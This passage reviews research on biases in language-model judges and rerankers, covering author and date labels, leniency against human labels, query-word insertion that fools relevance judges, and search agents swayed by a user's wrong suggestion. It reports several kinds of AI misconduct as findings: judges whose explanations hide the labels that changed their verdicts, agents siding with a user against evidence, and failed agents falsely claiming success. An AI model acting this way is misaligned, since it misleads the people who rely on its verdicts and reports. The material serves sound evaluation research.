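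*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) varied only what the prompt said about the answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two explanations for 100 questions and the better of two short stories for 100 writing prompts. The prompt labelled each text as coming from a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and kept the texts in the same order.

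GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was presented as the newer one and 42% when it was presented as the older. On stories, Gemini chose the first 83% of the time when the prompt credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when the credits were swapped. Many of the other shifts were between 3 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with only 100 pairs.

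Favouring an expert's explanation can be reasonable, because the prompt asked about correctness and a judge that can't check a fact has some reason to trust a specialist. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. It is harder to see why a story would be better because a human wrote it. In both cases, the bias is about the author, and the judge has no information about what the requester wants.

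Neither judge mentioned a label when explaining its choice. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even where swapping the labels had changed the result. The prompt asked only for a brief reason, so the omission doesn't prove concealment, but anyone relying on the explanations to check these judges would have missed the bias. A judge swayed by the requester's opinion might likewise leave that opinion out of its explanation.

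Experiments on models' internal states also suggest that deference to a source and agreement with a user are partly separate. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models from three open families the same wrong answer, sometimes from a source and sometimes from the user. They looked for a direction associated with each in the models' internal states. Removing the source direction lowered the models' compliance with the source by 65–80 points, while removing the user direction had a much smaller effect. The pattern was reversed for compliance with the user. Training a judge to stop agreeing with users might therefore leave its trust in experts largely intact.

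These experiments tested question answering. So did *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which found that models gave way much more often to an authority's view than to a user's. The two influences can combine when the user claims to be an expert. In Guo and colleagues' uncertainty experiments, a more expert user made Mistral and Qwen models more likely to switch answers, even on economics questions they had answered consistently. For GPT-5.4, expertise changed only how sharply switching rose with uncertainty. A professor who asks for an essay to be graded and adds "I think this is excellent" could influence a judge both as the user and as an authority.

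Prompting a judge to be more or less agreeable is a weak test of sycophancy when there is no user for it to agree with. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), models debated exam questions and a judge chose the final answer. The researchers used the system prompt to set the judge's sycophancy at levels from 1 to 8, and accuracy barely changed. The judges may have been robust, but the debate included no user with a preferred answer, so an agreeable judge had no obvious side to take.

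Researchers could separate the effects by showing a judge the same pair of answers several times and changing only one sentence: "I think A is better", "an expert thinks A is better", "I wrote A" or "an expert wrote A". Repeating each version with B in place of A would cancel out any real difference in quality. None of the experiments above includes all these conditions. They also don't test whether a judge prefers a reply that agrees with the user in the conversation being graded, the bias researchers have found in reward models.

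Some newer judges can look things up or run code before deciding, which might make them rely less on anyone's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines confirmation bias in these judges and separates shifts that make a correct verdict wrong from shifts that correct a wrong one. Both are possible because an opinion in the prompt may lead such a judge to check something it would otherwise have ignored, and so to correct its verdict.

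### Base models as judges

If instruction tuning makes judges sycophantic, a tuned model should follow the requester's opinion more than its base model does when both grade the same answers. No published experiment appears to test this. The closest comparison concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over another model's.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models answer the same requests and then had each model choose the better answer. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often a panel of three other models chose it. A higher rate for the judge suggests self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 25.6 points in the base model and 0.2 points in the tuned one. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of only 0.4 points in another comparison, so not all base models show a large gap.

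These results don't show that tuning removes bias. Each version judged its own answers, so the two Llama figures come from different texts. A poor judge can also look biased on this measure. If the panel prefers a model's answers 25% of the time and the model picks at random, it will choose its own answers half the time and show a gap of 25 points without favouring itself. Small base models are often poor at following a grading prompt, even with the two worked examples that Chen and colleagues gave them.

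*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* also compares training stages, but its results go in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made sycophancy worse, and applying SimPO, a form of preference optimisation, increased the failures. These results come from the benchmark of contradictory problems, so they concern accepting a false premise, and they apply to preference training rather than instruction tuning.

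A fair test of judges would compare each model's gradings with and without the requester's opinion. Researchers could give a base model and its tuned versions the same answers to grade under both conditions, and measure how far the opinion shifted each model's preference between the answers. A general habit of favouring one answer would largely cancel out, because it would affect both gradings. They would need to report the shift in log-odds, because a count of changed verdicts would understate the opinion's effect on tuned models, whose larger margins make their verdicts harder to change.

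## Audits of model grades against human labels

To audit a model judge for leniency, researchers have it grade human-labelled answers, with no opinion in the prompt, and compare its grades with the human labels.

An audit produces two rates, both measured against the human labels. The true positive rate is the share of valid answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of invalid answers that it rejects. A lenient judge has a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate, and a strict judge has the reverse.

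### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs submitted by high-school students. The same models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items were judged valid by all 14 models.

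Overall accuracy can be high even when a judge misses most invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that correctly classified 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time. A judge that approved everything would be right slightly more often, about 92.5% of the time.

The effect on a reported pass rate depends on how much of the work is good. If g is the share of valid outputs, then

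share accepted = g × true positive rate + (1 − g) × (1 − true negative rate)

Suppose that 70 of 100 outputs are valid, and that the judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones. It would accept about 67 of the valid outputs and 22 or 23 of the 30 invalid ones, for a total of about 90. If only 30 outputs were valid, it would still accept about 81. Two systems whose true pass rates differ by 40 points would therefore seem to differ by about 8. With 92.5% of outputs valid, as in Jain and colleagues' data, the same judge would inflate the pass rate by only about 2 points. Anyone who knows both of the judge's rates can use them to calculate the true pass rate from the one it reports.

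A correct pass rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate of the 14 judges (53.5%) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). In the example with 70 valid outputs, it would accept about 73, which is close to the correct number, but it would reject 11 valid outputs and accept 14 invalid ones.

The judges usually overestimated the quality of the feedback, but the largest error was an underestimate. One judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid. Nearly a tenth of all verdicts were missing or unusable, which may have lowered some of these estimates.

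### Lenient and strict judges on other tasks

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose a task on which people hardly ever disagree, having model judges compare short answers to trivia questions with reference answers. They estimated how often each judge marks an answer correct when it isn't following the human standard, where 0.5 would mean no lean either way. The estimate was 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for Llama 3 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B, a small model trained for judging.

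The judges closest to the human graders nevertheless wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. A lenient judge can do this if most of the answers are right, because it has many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Error counts are therefore a poor measure of leniency unless the researchers also report how many answers were right and how many were wrong.

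GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each caught at least 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. GPT-4 caught only 34% of answers that were too vague, and Llama 3 70B caught only 23%. One such answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", leaving out the numerals for the last three.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge grading GPT-4o's answers to legal questions sometimes failed vague answers that were incomplete but consistent with the facts, which human raters would pass. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which works out to a true positive rate of 85% and a true negative rate of 97%.

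Whether a judge counts as lenient or strict about a vague answer depends partly on how strictly the human graders marked such answers. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues more generally that comparing a system with an answer key measures it against that key, "not with respect to the universe".

More recent judges still tend to be lenient, with exceptions. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone. Annotators had labelled 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of them as failures. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 99.8% of the successes but only 46.3% of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced, at 91.1% and 88.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards strictness,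 at 80.9% and 87.2%.

Judges also erred in different directions in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot human-rights violations in responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar (an Arabic-focused model) missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

### Relevance labels

Audits of search labels mostly use collections from TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's annual evaluation of search systems. In the collections below, human assessors graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and researchers often count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

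*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TREC passages from 2019 and 2020. When the models chose only between relevant and non-relevant on the 2019 passages, they rated 19–38% of them higher than the assessors did and 4–11% lower. On the four-point scale, they rated 47–62% of them higher and 8–12% lower. The errors were mostly mild, since the models often gave a 1 or 2 to passages the assessors had graded 0, but rarely a 3.

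These figures are shares of all passages, so a model that labels carelessly but has no preference for approval will still tend to overrate more passages than it underrates. A passage that deserves a 0 can't be underrated, and search collections usually contain many more non-relevant documents than relevant ones. Careless labelling could therefore explain why Llama overrated 19% of passages and underrated 11%, but Gemma's 38% and 4% are harder to explain that way.

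Yu and colleagues also count some results from pairwise comparisons as overrating. They showed each model a better and a worse passage in both orders, and 24–45% of pairs got contradictory answers. When a model was consistent, it chose the better passage 85–93% of the time. The contradictions show that the models often couldn't tell the passages apart, or were swayed by their order. Counting this as overrating seems wrong, because a model that must choose one passage can't approve both.

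In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models of different sizes on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 collections. The assessors had marked 33% as relevant. Most of the better models marked many more, up to 84% for Cohere's Command-R+. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o marked 32% and GPT-4 marked 53%. GPT-4 marked only 31% with a prompt that asked for an explanation.

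*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three models on whole Wikipedia articles instead of short passages. The queries and human labels came from the 2009 and 2010 rounds of INEX, another evaluation of search systems. One model was very lenient and the other two were strict.

The table shows the true positive and true negative rates from both studies, in percent. The rates for web passages are approximate because they are calculated from Alaofi and colleagues' rounded figures. The Wikipedia rates are for 2009, and the non-relevant articles are ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100.

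| Documents | Judge | Relevant ones accepted | Non-relevant ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | Command-R+, short prompt | 99 | 23 |
| Web passages | Llama 3 70B, short prompt | 93 | 52 |
| Web passages | Claude 3 Opus, short prompt | 90 | 54 |
| Web passages | GPT-4, short prompt | 90 | 65 |
| Web passages | GPT-4, asked to explain | 64 | 85 |
| Web passages | GPT-4o, short prompt | 67 | 85 |
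| Wikipedia articles | Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 30 |
| Wikipedia articles | GPT-4.1-mini | 61 | 78 |
| Wikipedia articles | GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 81 |

GPT-4o and the human assessors marked almost the same share of web passages as relevant, but GPT-4o missed a third of the passages the assessors marked relevant and wrongly marked about as many non-relevant ones as relevant.

### Do query words fool the judge?

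Alaofi and colleagues noticed that the passages models wrongly accepted often contained query words. For GPT-4o, these passages contained 81% of the query words on average, compared with 71% for the passages it correctly rejected. To test whether the words caused the errors, the researchers inserted the query into 100-word strings of random words. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these strings perfectly relevant. When the researchers inserted the query into real but non-relevant passages, GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1. GPT-4o handled the random strings well, but all the models made more mistakes on the real passages.

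Yu and colleagues tested separately how a query's words and its meaning affect model grades. For the query "do goldfish grow", they added one of three sentences to a non-relevant passage: an answer that avoided the query's words, a meaningless sentence that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow", or the query itself. Gemma labelled most passages perfectly relevant once they contained the query, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. The meaningless sentence also raised grades, though Qwen still mostly gave a grade of 0.

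The models usually gave passages containing the real answer a 1 or 2, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. But a 2 seems fair, because in the scale Alaofi and colleagues used, it covers answers "hidden amongst extraneous information", and the rest of the passage here was irrelevant.

Unlike Alaofi and colleagues, Saha and colleagues concluded that query words don't have a strong link with wrong acceptances. Across the non-relevant articles in the top 100, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's probability that an article was relevant with the article's BM25 score, a standard measure of keyword matching. The rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 for the two years, where 1 would mean that both put the articles in the same order.

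The two findings are compatible, because query words can fool a judge without being the main reason Llama accepted 70% of these articles. Inserting a query shows that its words can cause a wrong acceptance, while a correlation shows how closely a model's errors follow keyword matching in the articles it grades. Articles in the top 100 probably all match their queries fairly well, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. BM25 also adjusts for article length and gives rare words more weight, so it isn't the same as the share of query words present. Saha and colleagues could run this test only on Llama, because the two GPT models returned no probabilities.

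### Validators that rarely dispute a label

Researchers also use models to check the labels in benchmarks. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested this on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. On 19 pairs, at most half of the people chose the intended sentence.

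Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each judged which sentence in every pair was more natural. They agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the labels that people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. As with the student feedback, agreement was high mainly because most labels were good.

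The models couldn't see the intended label, so their apparent deference to the benchmark may only mean that they share its authors' idea of correct grammar. In a follow-up, Tang and Qu showed them the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. The models then caught more of the unsupported labels (28–40%), but they also wrongly flagged more good ones. A model that defers to labels should have caught fewer, but the question had also changed, and 19 pairs are too few for a precise comparison.

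### Explanations of leniency

Jain and colleagues define the "agreeableness bias" they report only as a high true positive rate combined with a low true negative rate, which doesn't establish a cause. If assistant training had made models reluctant to criticise, a judge should approve more often than its base model when both grade the same answers, and it should lean towards approval on most tasks. None of these audits compares a judge with its base model.

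The direction of error also changes with the task. Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges, including GPT-4o-mini, and none rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid feedback. On the Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini rejected 81% of the non-relevant ones and accepted only 57% of the relevant ones. Llama 3.1 8B was very lenient with the articles but over-critical when Rabbani and colleagues asked it whether statements and speakers were correct. A general bias toward acceptance can't explain both results for either model.

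Alternatively, judges may be lenient because they miss errors. If so, they should catch obvious mistakes, miss subtle ones and become less lenient as they improve. That fits the trivia answers, where judges caught wrong names but not vague ones. It also fits a harder subset of the computer tasks, mostly runs on which annotators initially disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 69.7% of the failures in that subset, against 88.9% overall, and Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 1.5%, against 46.3% overall.

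Overlooking things could also make a judge strict, because a judge that misses the relevant part of a long article has no reason to accept it. Saha and colleagues found that models had trouble picking out a small relevant passage in a long article. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have been lenient on feedback because it missed errors, and strict on articles because it missed relevant passages. This would not explain why Llama was lenient on the same articles.

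Difficulty explains why a judge is unsure, but not which verdict it then gives. Accepting by default works well if over 92% of the feedback is valid, and badly if most of the runs have failed, as in the computer tasks. A judge that sees one item at a time has no information about these proportions.

Surface cues could make a judge more likely to approve work when it is uncertain. If so, removing the cue should make the judge stricter, and adding it to bad work should raise the score. Inserting query words did raise relevance grades. In the computer tasks, Sun and colleagues blame the agents' descriptions of their work, because failed agents often claimed success. When the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed the screenshots. But accuracy also fell by 7.2 points, so the text contained useful evidence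 too. Deleting only the final claim of success would better test the effect of that claim.

Bare claims seem to influence relevance judges less than query words do. Alaofi and colleagues also began some passages with the claim that the passage "contains the exact answer". All of the larger models except Command-R+ still gave random words a 0, and on real passages they made fewer mistakes with the claim added than with the query inserted. If the judges tended to agree with what they were told, the claim should have swayed them more. The models also answered with numbers from 0 to 3, so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain their leniency.

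Length is a less convincing explanation. If judges treat length as a sign of quality, a longer version of the same text should score higher. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages while keeping their meaning. All four judges gave the shorter versions lower grades. Lengthening raised the grades of poor passages but sometimes lowered those of very relevant ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested the effect of adding harmless padding to answers and reports a bias score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Length may therefore contribute to leniency in small judges, but it probably matters less in strong ones.

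The graded examples in a judge's prompt can make it lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B grade the same 200 answers to questions about videos several times, changing only the four graded examples in its prompt. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55.5% with one set of two accepted and two rejected examples, 58% with one accepted and three rejected, and 86% with three accepted and one rejected. On a second set of videos, where people accepted 63.5% of the answers, examples that were mostly accepted again raised the judge's acceptance rate, this time to 83%.

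The error counts from the first set of videos give the judge a true positive rate of about 63% and a true negative rate of about 54% with the balanced examples. With the mostly accepted examples, the rates were about 94% and 24%, very close to what Jain and colleagues found for most of their judges. Jain and colleagues' prompt contained a worked example, and the line of feedback it shows is marked valid. This may have contributed to their result, but nobody has rerun their audit with an invalid example.

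This evidence comes from one small judge and one set of mostly accepted examples, which also had a different mix of question types. Examples in the prompt can't explain the leniency in Alaofi and colleagues' tests, because their prompts had none.

### Why leniency is not enough to show sycophancy

Each of these causes can produce the same high true positive rate and low true negative rate, so the rates can't identify the cause. They also can't show whether a judge is sycophantic, because the audits never vary what the requester wants.

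Jain and colleagues told the judges in their prompt that a teaching assistant had written the feedback, though they also warned that it might be invalid. Some judges may have trusted the feedback because of its supposed author, which would be deference to a source rather than to the requester. Researchers could test this by attributing the same feedback to a student or to nobody.

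## Evidence on rerankers

A reranker can be lenient and still put documents in the right order. The arithmetic below shows which biases would change that order. No published study appears to have put a user's opinion in a reranking prompt and measured how the order changed, so the experiments described after the arithmetic are indirect evidence.

### When a bias changes the order

A pointwise reranker's score rises with the log-odds of "yes", log(P(yes) / P(no)), and log-odds of zero give a score of 0.5. Suppose a biased model's log-odds for a document have three parts:

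log-odds of "yes" = u + b + d

Here u is the value an unbiased model would give. The tilt b, the simplest form of leniency, is the same for every document. The shift d is zero except for documents that agree with the user.

Take three documents with unbiased values of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, where only the second agrees with the user. (These numbers are invented.)

| Document | Unbiased | With b = 1 | With d = 1.5 |
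|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second (agrees with the user) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Third | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A search engine that keeps every document scoring above zero should drop the third. With b = 1, it keeps all three in the same order, so counting the accepted documents would reveal the tilt but checking their order would not. With d = 1.5, it keeps the right two but ranks the second above the first, so only checking the order would reveal the shift.

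An agreeing document overtakes a better one that disagrees when d exceeds the difference between their unbiased values, which is 0.8 for the first two documents. If the third document were the agreeing one, d would have to exceed 2.5 for it to rank first. The same bias can therefore change the order of closely matched documents but not that of well-separated ones.

In a pairwise comparison, the tilt disappears. If the model prefers whichever document has the higher value, its preference depends on the difference:

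(u₁ + b + d₁) − (u₂ + b + d₂) = (u₁ − u₂) + (d₁ − d₂)

The shift remains unless both documents agree with the user or neither does.

Even a constant bias can change the order if the model gives coarse grades. Suppose it gives a 2 for values above 1.5, a 1 for values between 0 and 1.5, and a 0 for anything lower. Without bias, the three documents get 2, 1 and 0. With b = 1, they get 2, 2 and 1, so the first two tie. When a system reranks by grade, as *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) describes, tied passages keep their order from the first search. The second document would therefore stay on top if the keyword search had put it there.

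Probabilities can produce near-ties too. According to *ERank* (2025), models that reason before answering give far more scores below 0.00001 or above 0.99999 (log-odds of about 11.5) than models that don't. Software that keeps enough digits preserves the order of these scores, but rounding would turn many of them into ties, and a bias towards "yes" would put more documents in the top group.

In practice, leniency may also vary between documents. In the audits, inserting a query's words raised some passages' grades, and a bias like that can reorder documents regardless of what the user believes. A shift that differs between documents is therefore evidence of sycophancy only if it follows the user's belief.

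Some changes of wording seem to act much like a constant tilt. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) tested "decision models", which developers train to answer questions with well-calibrated probabilities. (If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the passages it scores at 0.7 are relevant.) When asked whether a passage answers the query, decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than published rerankers. Asking a looser question about relevance removed that advantage but hardly changed the ranking. A constant tilt would have this effect, but so would any other shift that preserves the order.

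Whether a tilt matters also depends on how developers turn scores into labels. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used pointwise rerankers to label passages as relevant or not, in two ways. In the first, they used the word the model produced, "true" or "false", as the label, so a tilt would distort the labels. In the second, they chose a score cut-off on one year's TREC data and applied it to another year's, which would correct for a tilt that stayed the same across both years.

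Poor labels can also produce a good ranking of search systems. With the first method, labels from monoT5-3B, an older reranker, agreed with the 2022 assessors much less than a GPT-4o judge's labels did (0.279 against 0.421, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the monoT5-3B labels ranked the 60 competing systems almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.879 against 0.905 for GPT-4o.

### Search agents given a wrong answer

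The closest available experiment tested search agents, which write their own queries, choose which results to open and then answer a question. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about invented people and works, so the models couldn't rely on memory. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents supported the right author, three supported a wrong one, and the rest were irrelevant.

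In one condition, the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Maren Corvane was the wrong author. The agent could make up to eight calls in total. Each call either ran a keyword search, which returned up to three short extracts, or opened a full document.

The table compares this condition with one where the user suggested nothing, using about 200 questions per model. The first three columns of figures show, in percentage points, how much the suggestion lowered the agent's accuracy, the share of runs where a search returned a document contradicting the user, and the share where the agent opened such a document. The last two show how much accuracy changed when Xiao and Yu kept the wrong suggestion and added an instruction.

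| Model | Accuracy lost | Contrary document found less often | Contrary document opened less often | Told to seek contrary evidence | Told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
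| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested | not tested |

The suggestion had no detectable effect on the three larger Claude models in the table. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses for a reliable comparison.

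The other six models failed at different stages. The two GPT models, Luna and Sol, mostly failed to find the contrary documents. After opening one, Luna gave the user's wrong answer 12% of the time and Sol never did. When the user suggested no answer, Luna still gave that wrong answer 19% of the time after opening a contrary document, so there is no sign that it weighed the documents in the user's favour.

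Qwen3-Next usually still found contrary documents but opened far fewer of them. This failure most resembles a reranking error, because choosing which results to open involves judging their relevance from short extracts.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax still opened contrary documents about as often as they did with no suggestion, or only slightly less often, but they were more likely to give that answer even after opening one. In runs where it had opened a contrary document, GLM-5 gave the user's answer 25% of the time, compared with 1% when the user had suggested nothing. The rates were 18% and 5% for Haiku, and 45% and 23% for MiniMax. These rates are approximate because they count any wrong answer that mentions the user's candidate. Still, these three models look the most like chatbots that side with a user against the evidence.

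Xiao and Yu don't claim to have shown sycophancy, and note that their results also fit confirmation bias or trust in the user. A simpler explanation for the GPT models may be that they copied the user's words. The suggested name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries when the user had mentioned it and in 14% otherwise. The search tool matches keywords, so a query with the name brings up documents that contain it, whatever the agent's reason for including it. The user had also asked the agent to check the suggestion, so searching for the name was a sensible first step, but the agent was wrong to stop there.

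The experiment had no condition in which someone other than the user suggested the name. That control matters because, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models frequently moved towards a claim whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's belief. When a source described as reliable contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. Some agents may therefore follow any suggestion in the prompt, including correct ones. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a correct suggestion from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most.

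Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering helped Luna and Sol more than telling them to read both sides by finding a source that supported each candidate they had already seen. An agent that has seen only the user's candidate can follow the second instruction without learning anything new.

GLM-5 gained 30.1 points when told to seek contrary evidence, although it opened contrary documents only 1.5 points more often. The instruction probably changed how it used the documents it was already reading. MiniMax opened contrary documents 7 points more often but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu tested the instructions on only six models and describe these trials as exploratory.

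In another experiment in the same paper, the first page of results given to agents always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers swapped their positions. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 points. The effect on Fable 5 was unclear because some responses were missing. When the researchers instead put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. A reranker that moved an agreeing document up one place could therefore change an agent's answer, even if a person reading both documents would have noticed the conflict.

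### Roles and reputations

Other studies have measured the effect of changing a few words in a ranking prompt, although the words didn't express a user's opinion. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) began the prompt by telling the model what kind of search assistant it was, and varied three words in that description. For example, they described a "reliable" assistant that ranks passages "carefully" or a "clumsy" one that ranks them "wrongly".

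They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which rates the top ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 9.4 and 55.5 on the 2019 TREC queries with negative descriptions, depending on the three words used. Keyword search alone scored 50.6 on those queries in Dinzinger and colleagues' tests, so reranking with the worst descriptions was much worse than leaving the documents in their original order. Positive descriptions gave more consistent results.

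These effects can't come from a constant shift in scores, because that would leave a pointwise ranking unchanged. The model may have given wrong answers because the prompt described an assistant that gives wrong answers. The effects also depended on the prompt format. With pointwise prompts, every positive description beat the plain prompt and every negative one did worse. With pairwise prompts, some negative descriptions beat the plain prompt, and a few did at least as well as positive ones.

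Wang and colleagues also tested where in the model the role takes effect. They ran the model with a negative role, replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded under a positive role, and checked whether the answer recovered. It did when they replaced activity at the role's words in the early layers, or at the final word of the prompt in the later layers. Replacing activity at the words of the query or document had almost no effect, which suggests that the model processes the role largely separately from the text it is ranking.

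A user's opinion would probably have to affect scores differently. The instruction to be clumsy applies equally to every document, but a model can favour documents that agree with the user only by comparing the opinion with what each document says. Wang and colleagues' results show that pointwise scores are sensitive to words that have no bearing on relevance, but they give little reason to expect that an opinion would bias scores toward one side.

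*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) studies a bias that does differ between documents. For each of 250 research questions in computer science, eight models each recommended one of ten papers. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts the same and changed the venue, the citation count, and the authors' affiliations and h-indexes (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written).

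When the researchers swapped these details between high- and low-prestige papers, 39.2% of the recommendations changed. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably overstate the effect of prestige, because they don't exclude recommendations that would have changed if the same prompt had been run twice. The models ran at their default settings, which normally involve some randomness. Only 40.9% of the changes were towards a paper with higher prestige.

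The shares of recommendations are more convincing, because random changes should roughly cancel out. The most prestigious papers' share fell from 52.1% with their real details to 32.5% after the swap, while the low-prestige papers' share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Since the abstracts hadn't changed, the models must have relied partly on reputation.

Adding prestige had a smaller effect. When the researchers gave middling papers elite credentials, 21.7% of recommendations changed, and 68.2% of those changes were to a paper with higher prestige. But the share of recommendations going to middling papers rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%.

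Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly worked. Under a strict instruction to judge the abstract alone, they changed their recommendations after a swap 31.4% of the time, down from 44.2%. A milder instruction, which listed things not to consider, raised the combined rate for the three leading commercial models by 3.9 percentage points. The strict instruction also reduced the share of explanations that mentioned prestige, from 31.6% to 7.6%. This fall was much steeper than the fall in changed recommendations, so the explanations are a poor guide to what influenced the choice, as with the judges that never mentioned an author label.

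In the formula, prestige adds a shift that varies between documents and is large enough to change which one comes first. But the shift depends only on the paper being ranked, so it would be the same for any user. Jinadu and colleagues point out that following prestige wouldn't be a bias if the user had asked for highly cited work.

### Base models, assistants and trained rerankers

If assistant training makes models favour the user's side when they rank documents, an assistant's rankings should shift further towards that side than its base model's. No one appears to have measured this shift in either kind of model. Researchers have compared how well the two kinds rank documents, which doesn't measure the shift but does affect how anyone could test for it.

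Early comparisons avoided yes-or-no questions because base models aren't trained to answer them. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-source Large Language Models are Strong Zero-shot Query Likelihood Models*, instead measured how probable the model found the user's query after reading a document:

score = average of log P(next query token | prompt, document, query so far)

A document about goldfish makes the query "do goldfish grow" more probable than a document about tax does, so it scores higher. The model never states whether a document is relevant, so there is no answer that a tendency to say "yes" could bias.

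The table shows nDCG@10, averaged over four collections. The scores also include a small contribution from keyword search, which scored 38.9 by itself.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 51.1 | 45.1 (Alpaca) |
| LLaMA 13B | 50.9 | 50.4 (StableVicuna) |
| Falcon 7B | 52.2 | 47.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 53.1 | 50.7 |

The instruction-tuned versions did worse in all four pairs, though one difference is tiny. But tuning helped when the training examples included writing questions about a text. T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 40.3, while FlanT5, which was tuned on such examples, scored 53.1.

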